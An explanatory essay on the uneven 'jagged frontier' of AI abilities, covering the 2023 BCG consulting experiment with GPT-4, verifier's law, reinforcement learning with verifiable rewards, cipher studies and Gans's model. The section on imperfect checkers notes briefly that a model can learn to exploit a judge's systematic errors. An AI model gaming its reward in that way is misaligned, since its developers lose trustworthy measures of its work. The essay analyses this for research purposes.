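# Verifier's law and the jagged frontier of AI capabilities

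## 2023: the consulting experiment that named the jagged frontier

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between the tasks that artificial intelligence does well and those it does badly. It is jagged because an AI system may outdo trained professionals at one task and then fail at another that they consider no harder, often with no warning to the user. In early 2023, a chatbot could produce ten usable ideas for a new product in seconds and then get basic arithmetic wrong. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later called this unevenness jagged intelligence. In 2025, another researcher, Jason Wei, proposed verifier's law, the idea that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check.

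These systems are large language models, programs that generate text one short piece at a time. In 2023, developers built them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model worked through a very large collection of text and learned to predict the next piece of each passage, with a small adjustment to its internal numbers after each prediction. The model absorbed grammar, facts and many of the patterns of reasoning that people write down, but it tended to continue a text rather than answer a question. So the developers then tuned it on human ratings. People compared several answers to the same request and marked the better ones, a second model learned to predict those judgements, and further training made the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model would score highly. OpenAI made GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, in this way. Neither stage produced a list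 of what the finished model could do, so users had to find out largely by trial and error.

### The design

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The team, which included Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, ran its experiment with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm where several of the authors worked. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, with more graders and somewhat smaller effects on quality.

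The participants were 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each spent five hours on the experiment, and a good performance counted towards their annual bonus. Everyone first did a practice task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. One group worked without AI. A second used GPT-4 (the version available at the end of April 2023) through a chat tool that recorded every exchange. The third had the same tool plus videos and documents giving an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to a model).

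The researchers also assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work. One group of 385 developed a new product for a fictional footwear company. Their 18 tasks ran from listing at least ten ideas for a shoe in an underserved market, through dividing the market into segments, to writing a press release and an inspirational memo to employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the sequence matched the real process from idea to launch. The other group of 373 worked on a single strategy case about a clothing company. BCG professionals designed both assignments to be realistic and similarly complex, but pretests had indicated that GPT-4 could handle the product tasks and not the strategy case.

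### Inside the frontier

Shoe ideas can't be marked correct or incorrect, so the researchers used human ratings to measure quality. Business students scored each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. Three students scored each answer, and the researchers averaged the scores over all 18 questions.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
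|---|---|---|---|
| **18 product tasks** | | | |
| Mean quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Strategy case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Mean coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The two groups with GPT-4 together completed 12.2% more tasks than the group without it, a rise of about ten percentage points from a base of 82%. They also worked 25.1% faster, measured by the time they took to reach the eighteenth and last task, since everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes. The quality of their work was 32% higher on average, with gains in all four categories of question.

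The graders may simply have liked fluent prose, so the researchers controlled for spelling and grammar errors, which hardly changed the result. They then had design students with footwear experience grade the whole set again, and those graders saw an even larger effect, 1.6 to 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. When design students judged only the creativity of the individual shoe ideas, the advantage shrank to between 12% and 14%. The benefit therefore appeared in each evaluation, but its size depended a good deal on who was judging and what they were asked to judge. In the 2023 version, which used two graders per answer, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had put the improvement at more than 40%.

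Consultants who did badly on the practice task gained the most. The lower half improved by 31% over their own baseline and the upper half by 11%, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), published by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, which one of the study's authors co-founded.

### The strategy case

The case concerned Kleding, a fictional company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Participants received a spreadsheet of financial data by brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice and suggested what to do with the brand.

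The task was difficult because details in the interviews changed what the figures in the spreadsheet meant. The spreadsheet looked complete, and someone who used it alone would reach a plausible recommendation, but a careful reader of both files would choose differently. GPT-4 tended to give the wrong recommendation even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews. According to the Harvard institute, it handled the figures correctly but missed the point in the interviews.

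BCG consultants marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect. The share of participants who got it right was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. The journal abstract describes the two GPT-4 groups combined as "19% less likely" to produce a correct solution. That figure is in percentage points, since the share fell from 84.5% to about 65%, a relative drop of roughly 23%.

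People with AI also finished sooner, by 18% with the tool alone and by 30% with the overview as well. The researchers' explanation is that consultants relied too much on GPT-4, adopting its analysis when they should have questioned it. The shorter working times fit this explanation, as does the fact that consultants were free to reject the tool's answer. Still, the experiment randomised access to GPT-4, not trust in it, so over-reliance remains an inference from the outcome. The overview group's poor result is also suggestive, since it is roughly what one would expect if the videos made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its errors. But the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak support for any explanation based on training.

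Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part also rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was the right choice. Notes written with AI scored 6.90 and 7.33, against 5.86 for those written without it. Even among the incorrect notes, those written with access to GPT-4 scored about a point and a half higher, so a chief executive would have found the wrong advice better argued than it would have been without AI.

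### Two arms, two yardsticks

The results of the two arms differ partly because the arms were graded differently. Human raters scored work done with AI higher in both. The harm in the strategy case shows up only because that case had an objectively correct answer to check the recommendation against. If the researchers had collected only ratings of coherence, they would have recorded a second success for GPT-4. The shoe tasks had no correct answer, so nobody could check the marketing plans in the same way.

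The two kinds of grading also differed in reliability. On the strategy case, GPT-4 used as a grader agreed with the human graders about correctness more than 97% of the time. On the shoe tasks, the graders' marks diverged much more. A standard index of exact agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.34, although an index that gives partial credit for near misses came to 0.81. Averaging over three graders and 18 questions removes enough of this noise to make a difference between groups of over a hundred people fairly reliable, but the ratings still don't measure whether the plan would sell shoes.

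So GPT-4 helped with the work whose results were hard to check and hurt performance on the work that had a checkable answer. Someone who expects AI to be strongest where answers are easiest to check might have predicted the reverse. One case is weak evidence against that view, and an answer that experts can recognise as correct once they know it differs from one that a computer can test thousands of times during training. But the result does rule out the simplest version of the view, in which any task with a right answer falls inside the frontier.

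### What the experiment can support

The researchers decided in advance which tasks would fall inside the frontier and which outside. They tested both sets several times before the experiment and adjusted them until GPT-4 could do one and not the other. According to the working paper, they designed the strategy case so that GPT-4 would make an error. Mollick wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that finding a task on which the AI could not reach the correct answer "wasn't easy", and the working paper attributed the difficulty to the model's capability. Because the researchers selected the tasks this way, the figures cannot show what share of a consultant's work lay outside the frontier in 2023.

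The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which the journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* acknowledges as an inherent limitation. With 373 participants, the fall in accuracy on that task is well established, but more participants would not show whether accuracy would also fall on other cases with misleading spreadsheets or on tasks where AI fails in quite different ways. The claim that the two arms were equally hard also rests mainly on their designers' judgement, because the mean rating of 4.38 and the success rate of 84.5% are on different scales.

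The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance. This guards against choosing statistics afterward to make the comparisons between groups look better. The filing did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail, so the frontier is best understood as a reasonable interpretation of the results, not a hypothesis the experiment was designed to test.

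It is also somewhat unclear whether the frontier describes the performance of AI or of the people using it. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues defined it by what AI can do, with some tasks easy for it and others of seemingly similar difficulty beyond it. The 2026 definition depends on whether AI assistance makes people's work better or worse. The two definitions can classify the same task differently, because users may catch a model's mistakes or spoil its good output. The researchers graded only people, with and without the tool, and did not report how GPT-4 would have scored alone on either set of tasks.

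The distinction may matter little for the shoe tasks. The working paper compared each submitted answer with the most similar response GPT-4 had given that person. It counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided that number by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 meant a verbatim copy. The most common average score was around 0.87, which corresponds to changing a few words, and people who kept more of GPT-4's text tended to get higher marks. Much of what the graders rated was therefore close to GPT-4's writing. But some consultants may have reached that text through several rounds of careful prompting, and the measure cannot distinguish them from those who pasted in the first reply.

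The experiment still shows that the same version of the same model, used by people from the same firm, raised performance on one set of realistic tasks and lowered it on another. It does not show why the boundary fell where it did, because the two sets of tasks differed in too many ways at once. The shoe tasks were short, open-ended and of a kind that people write about constantly. The strategy case was one longer piece of work with a single right answer, and it required reconciling two documents that GPT-4 had never seen. To find out which of those differences mattered, the researchers would have had to change one while holding the others fixed.

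## 2024 to 2025: verifiability is proposed as the cause

Ten months after the consulting paper, Karpathy gave the same unevenness a second name in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on X from 25 July 2024. The post described language models that could solve complex mathematics problems but struggled with "some very dumb problems". They misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger and made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of kinds of dogs or flowers from pictures couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. A better-known example, listed on a reference page also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, is that models for a long time counted two r's in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks such as "str" and "awberry" rather than letter by letter.

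Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the consulting paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange. Unlike in the consulting experiment, the models in Karpathy's examples worked alone, so a user's excessive trust in the tool cannot explain the miscounted letters.

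Karpathy thought the main cause was a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and doesn't know. He expected developers to fix this with something more sophisticated than training models to imitate human labellers. He did not mention verifiability, which would have been an odd explanation for these failures because a few lines of code can check letter counts, decimal comparisons and tic-tac-toe moves.

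### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, who had worked on the training methods concerned, proposed the explanation from verifiability a year later, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). He had helped to create OpenAI's o1 model and was at Meta by October 2025, according to Kim (2025), in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. Wei began by observing that solving a task and checking a solution can take very different amounts of effort. A Sudoku puzzle takes many trials to solve, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet is harder to check than to propose, since anyone can suggest "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a second, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population.

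People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading it.

Wei then stated the law: the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He added a forecast, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. His reasoning was that a way to check solutions is also a way to practise, because a model can make an attempt, receive a score and adjust. He broke verifiability down into five properties:

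1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, as well as pass or fail them.

The first property limits the others. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows formally that where people disagree about the right answer, no fixed yes-or-no checker can be perfectly accurate.

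Wei's main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. That problem has all five properties, and Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. AlphaEvolve is a slightly awkward example for a law about training, though, because it searches for the answer to one problem and doesn't necessarily get better at others.

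Wei's post addresses the jagged frontier in only one sentence, near the end. There Wei predicted "a jagged edge of intelligence", in which AI would be much smarter at verifiable tasks because they are so much easier to solve. The post does not mention the consulting experiment.

### How a model learns from a checker

The training method behind Wei's argument is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. RLVR works like the human-ratings stage of GPT-4's training, but replaces the second model, which predicted people's judgements, with a program that checks each answer.

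Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out the procedure for a model that attempts the same mathematics problem eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. The checker compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight pass. The mean reward is then 2/8, or 0.25. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the mean:

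- for each of the two that passed, 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- for each of the six that failed, 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The same advantage applies to every piece of text in an attempt, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets as much credit as a sound solution. A popular version of the method, group relative policy optimization, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation here is 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58.

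If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If all eight pass, the mean is 1, but every advantage is still 0 and the model again learns nothing. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups (0.99 to the eighth power). Even on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups whose attempts all pass or all fail at 44%.

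A perfect checker is therefore useless until the model sometimes succeeds. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit with a simplified mathematical treatment of the training, in which the chance of a right answer stays at zero if it starts there. They treat each problem separately, so their analysis leaves out the possibility that practice on easier problems produces the first success on a harder one. Even then, earlier stages of training have to supply some initial successes. Wei's condition that a task be "possible to solve" doesn't quite cover this, because a task can be possible in principle but far beyond the model being trained on it.

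### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes, and how much the mistakes matter depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted attempts are right. If half of the attempts were right, the same checker would accept 5,000 right ones and 250 wrong ones, and about 95% of the accepted attempts would be right. A test suite that works well on easy programming problems may therefore accept mostly wrong solutions to hard ones.

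In the example, a right attempt always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it only one time in twenty, so on average training still favours right answers. Rad and colleagues show that, in their analysis, the direction of learning depends only on the difference between those two rates. While the difference is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. If the checker passes wrong answers more often than right ones, the model gets steadily worse. They found the same turning point when they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards.

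Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how verification errors affect training on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they inverted, with a set probability, all the test results for a group of attempts. At 20%, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results, and at 30% within about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Performance fell substantially at 40%. They also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.90 with real tests, 0.87 with a larger judge and 0.70 with a smaller one.

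Each judge was used in only one training run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, there is reason to expect a judge's errors to do more damage than random ones. The artificial errors were generated afresh each time a problem came up, so they could not keep rewarding the same wrong answer. If a judge always misses the same kind of mistake, training rewards that mistake every time. Wei's fourth property therefore combines how often a checker errs with whether a model can learn to exploit the errors, and these matter to different degrees.

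### Karpathy's second explanation

By November 2025 Karpathy had moved to an explanation much like Wei's. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) argued that someone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked which tasks people could specify as fixed rules, such as typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argued, the better question is whether a task is verifiable, meaning that a model can practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one.

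Wei's list is mostly about checking the result, while Karpathy's covers the whole process of practicing a task, including whether it can be repeated. The difference matters for a task like negotiating a merger, where the outcome may be clear enough to score but nobody can rerun the negotiation ten thousand times with the same people.

Karpathy also made a stronger claim than Wei, who had predicted a jagged edge. He wrote that verifiability is already "what's driving" the jagged frontier. In his account, mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers advance quickly, while creative work, strategic work and tasks that need context and common sense lag behind, because progress on them has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over. His list of verifiable tasks also included the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure watch time precisely, but watch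 time is a poor guide to whether the videos were good. A task can therefore pass Karpathy's three tests while the thing people care about remains unchecked.

A month later, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) identified o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of a model trained with RLVR, and described the method as a major new stage of training in 2025. Developers had found that RLVR improved capability a lot for its cost, so they used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size but went through much longer reinforcement learning. As a result, Karpathy wrote, their abilities "spike" near verifiable domains.

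Karpathy gives no way to tell how far "in the vicinity" extends beyond tasks that can be checked. Code has tests, for example, but most architecture decisions in a software project don't. Without a limit, a strong result on an uncheckable task can count as spillover, and a weak result can count as confirmation that verifiability is the cause.

Wei and Toner both named other influences besides verifiability. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of a talk at Stanford, Wei also expected faster progress on digital tasks, tasks that people find easy and tasks with plenty of data, and said that a clear metric can make up for missing data. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner listed verifiability first among four sources of unevenness. The others were whether a user can give the model all the relevant context, whether anyone is trying to make it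 fail, and whether the work is physical.

### The evidence from benchmarks

Wei's evidence for the law was that most benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing models) proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he added that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This undercuts his evidence, because if nearly every task in the record is easy to check, the record can't show that AI does worse on tasks that are hard to check. The record would look the same if verifiability made no difference and AI were improving at everything.

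In an earlier essay, on the same blog page as *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei wrote that language models became good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good benchmarks for those tasks, so researchers stopped measuring them. Both tasks have many acceptable answers and no simple answer key. AI mastered them anyway, but a count of solved benchmarks would largely miss them.

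In his year in review, Karpathy describes benchmarks as verifiable "almost by construction" and says that teams at the AI companies build training environments close to the benchmark problems. They can do this only because solutions to the problems can be checked, which supports the law in its narrow form. But it also means that solving a benchmark may show little about a model's abilities beyond similar problems.

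A fair test would need tasks of every degree of verifiability, matched for features such as length and the amount of relevant training text. It would also need a scale, but Wei does not say how to combine the five properties into a number, or whether to measure ease of training in attempts, computing power or money. If ease of training were literally proportional to verifiability, a task with no verifiability would be impossible to train for, which is hard to believe given the examples of summarisation and translation. A looser, more sensible reading is that the more verifiable of two tasks is easier to train for, other things being equal. The forecast that tasks "will be solved" is looser still, because Wei gave a deadline, of a few years, only for problems with all five properties.

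*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares the number of tool calls a model makes to find an answer on the web with the number it makes to check one. Checking took fewer calls for most of the paper's research tasks, and the gap was larger for harder tasks.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared a wider range of tasks, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. One model answered the questions and another judged the answers. The gain from verification was the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If 40% of all answers are right and 60% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions of factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much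 the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were also smaller for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

These measurements are of asymmetry, while the law is about verifiability. All nine benchmarks in the study by Lu and colleagues have answer keys or fixed rules, so a program could mark them instantly and a developer could use them for RLVR. Wei's 900-digit sums have almost no asymmetry, but a computer can also check them instantly and perfectly, so under the law they should be among the easiest tasks to train.

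### The law and the consulting tasks

The 2023 consulting experiment is a rough test of verifier's law that doesn't depend on popular benchmarks. Its two kinds of work differ greatly on Wei's five properties.

| Property | Shoe product tasks | Clothing strategy case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | No single right answer | One right brand |
| Fast to verify | Someone has to read and score each answer | Seconds, with the answer key |
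| Scalable to verify | Only with more graders | Yes, a program can compare brand names |
| Low noise | Graders often gave different marks | Mostly, though a random guess among three brands is right a third of the time |
| Continuous reward | Yes, scores from 1 to 10 | No, right or wrong |

The strategy case has the first three properties and most of the fourth. The shoe tasks clearly have only the fifth, yet GPT-4 helped with them and not with the strategy case.

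The experiment doesn't refute Verifier's law, because the law makes no prediction about GPT-4 on this case. Wei's claim is about how easy it is to train a model on a task, and nobody had trained GPT-4 on a large supply of strategy cases with answer keys. One case with a key is enough to grade 373 consultants, but training a model would take thousands of different cases. GPT-4 also came before large-scale RLVR, which Karpathy says began with o1 in late 2024.

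But if the law doesn't apply to GPT-4, as this reply holds, then verifiability cannot be the whole cause of the 2023 pattern, because the frontier was already jagged before developers trained models against automatic checkers on a large scale. Karpathy's examples from July 2024 support the same conclusion.

One could defend the explanation by counting human ratings as a kind of check, which fits the graders' preference for work done with GPT-4 fairly well because developers had tuned the model on such ratings. But verifiability would then cover anything a person can score, including work without an objective answer, and hardly any task would count as hard to verify under the law.

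The more defensible claim is that, from late 2024, RLVR may have pushed an already uneven frontier outward, and fastest where checks were good. If so, the gains since then should be largest on tasks with reliable automatic checks, and a model that excels at one such task should rarely be poor at another that is just as easy to check and practise.

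## 2025 to 2026: checkable tasks that models fail, and the case for training data

In an April 2026 talk at AI Ascent, a conference run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy gave an example that verifiability alone could not explain. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a model whether to drive or walk. The leading models of the time advised walking because the car wash was so close, which would leave the car at home. According to *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a transcript of the talk, he called it "insane" that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program and still give this advice.

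A program could instantly check the one-word answer, so the lack of a check doesn't explain the failure. As in the strategy case, there may still be too few such questions for training. Karpathy gave no failure rate. People share the question because models get it wrong, so it shows that gaps exist but little about how common they are.

Karpathy's new explanation was "some kind of combination" of "verifiable" and "labs care". AI companies build practice environments for work that earns money, such as programming, and leave out many tasks that they could check just as easily. Karpathy (2026) repeated this in a post on X, writing that companies choose what to put into their reinforcement learning data based on revenue, but added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the account.

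A more exact-looking version also circulates online, in which a spike in capability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula appears on Karpathy's blog, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), but in a part that he labels as AI-generated. He had read that part and thought it had no glaring mistakes. The formula is hard to take literally. Companies focus training on tasks largely because the tasks have economic value, so multiplying training attention by economic value partly counts the same thing twice.

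Karpathy's other example was chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy credited this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining text, though many people took it for general progress. He said this was public information he had seen on the internet, but named no document. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the anecdote can't show how much of the gain came from the added games. If he is right, though, a company can produce a spike in capability by choosing to add data, without any checker. A computer can easily check who won a game of chess, but in his account the model improved by training on the text of games, and nothing scored its moves.

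The "labs care" explanation is hard to test from outside. AI companies seldom publish what they train on, so people tend to infer a company's interest in a task from how well its model does it, which makes the explanation fit any result. Training-data coverage needs a measure that doesn't depend on the model's performance.

### The cipher experiments

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had such a measure in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Someone who can undo one of the 25 possible shifts can undo the others the same way.

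To estimate how common each shift is in training data, the researchers counted how often it appears in C4, a large public collection of web text. The most common were 1, which people use to explain the idea; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on online message boards. They then gave the models 100 ordinary sentences from a news site at every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt named the shift and included a worked example.

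GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and at least 50% at a shift of 13. At all other shifts it decoded less than 3%, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

Difficulty can't account for this, because a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3. The chunks in which models receive text can't explain it either, since both models could spell 1,000 test words almost perfectly. Verifiability also fails as an explanation, because the same few lines of code mark all 25 shifts. One result doesn't fit the training-data explanation. GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from C4.

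Accuracy depended on how likely the wording of the answer was, as well as on the type of task. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes could be fluent. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

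This is close to the comparison the consulting experiment lacked, because coverage varies while the procedure and the check stay the same. It shows that uneven coverage alone can produce a jagged frontier. But both models predate large-scale RLVR, so it doesn't show whether practice against a checker would have smoothed the results.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, the model Karpathy identified as the first product of RLVR. They compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words (common) or from the second letters (rare). Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions than on the common ones, while o1 did about equally well on both.

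But many of o1's scores were close to 100%, which could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse alphabetical order. When the encoded messages were less likely sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes generated more text for one version of a task than for the other. It formed first-letter acronyms correctly 100% of the time and second-letter ones 99.9% of the time, but generated far more text for the second-letter ones.

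The answer's wording still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes how this can happen in a reasoning model. QwQ-32B, an open model, had to decode messages made of random nonsense words. It often went back over its answer because the decoded text didn't look like English, and ran out of space before giving a final one.

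Reasoning training seems to have removed much of the penalty for rare tasks, but not all of it. This is good evidence that coverage is a cause of the jagged frontier, and modest evidence that a model can overcome poor coverage through practice. The evidence for practice is only modest because OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained o1, and because o1 also writes out long intermediate steps, which would help with letter-by-letter work however the model had learned to write them.

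Ciphers are also an unusually favourable case, because a program can generate millions of them with their solutions. A company that wanted better scores on a shift of 2 could produce the missing data in an afternoon. Wei's own example of scarce data, from the talk at Stanford, is translation into Tlingit, a language of Alaska and western Canada with very few speakers. No program can produce correct Tlingit sentences from a rule, so they have to come from those speakers and the few existing texts. There is also no easy automatic check on a translation, so Wei's point that a clear metric can make up for missing data hardly applies here.

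### Gans's model of the gaps

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a mathematical model of uneven coverage in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that wanders randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers, while distant ones may have very different answers.

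The AI has the right answer at certain points, scattered at random. For a task between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers, which gives the best possible estimate. If the task is at distances *a* and *b* from the two points, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). In a gap of length 8, this error is 2 in the middle, about 0.9 one unit from either end, and zero at the ends. The average error over any gap is one sixth of the gap's length. Because the gaps differ in length, a model can be excellent on one task and poor on another nearby.

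Gans's main prediction is that users will run into more errors than they would expect from an evaluation that gives every gap equal weight. He compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

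Gans also predicts that better models will stay jagged. Doubling the number of known points cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The spans remain just as uneven relative to each other, but they are shorter in absolute terms. The span under the walker now averages 3.4 metres, so a user who can tolerate 6 metres has no reason to avoid the bridge. Whether users notice the remaining jaggedness depends on how much error their work allows.

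Gans derives these results from assumptions and does not estimate the gaps in any real system. The most important assumption is that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. People often ask about topics others have written about, which would put their tasks closer to the known points and weaken the paradox. The model also doesn't distinguish between coverage and verifiability as explanations, because a known point could come from pretraining text or from later practice against a checker. Verification in the model is something the user does, and someone who can easily check an answer can use a less reliable AI.

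### Where the first successes come from

Coverage and verifiability also interact during training, because RLVR needs a first success, and the model's chance of reaching one depends largely on what it learned earlier. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table shows this chance for groups of eight attempts.

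| Chance of success per attempt (*p*) | Chance of any success in 8 attempts | Attempts needed for a 57% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 843 |

The checker is perfect in all three rows. A company can make up for a low *p* with more attempts, but the last row requires about a hundred times as many as the first. Alternatively, it can first raise *p* by adding relevant text or worked examples. Models can therefore improve at very different speeds on two tasks that are equally easy to check, and a model that is good at one may well be poor at the other.

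Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can take a model beyond what it could already do with enough tries. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, such as a single attempt, but the base models scored higher when *k* was large.

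A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem half the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second, so it is more reliable but narrower. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from about 26% to 50%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average is 96%, while the trained model's average stays at 50%.

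Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". If so, coverage sets the limit of the frontier, and RLVR makes a model more reliable within it. That would still matter a great deal in practice, because a solution that appears once in 256 attempts is no use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Raising its frequency to one in two would look like a new ability to almost any user.

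*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is probably the most direct reply, since it defends RLVR without outside help. It argues that RLVR improves small steps that a model can already do, and that the improved steps combine into lines of reasoning the base model did not have. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.6% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. The base model's scores on the full problem would not have suggested this improvement. The process requires easier problems that exercise the same steps, so it extends the reach of coverage but still depends on it.

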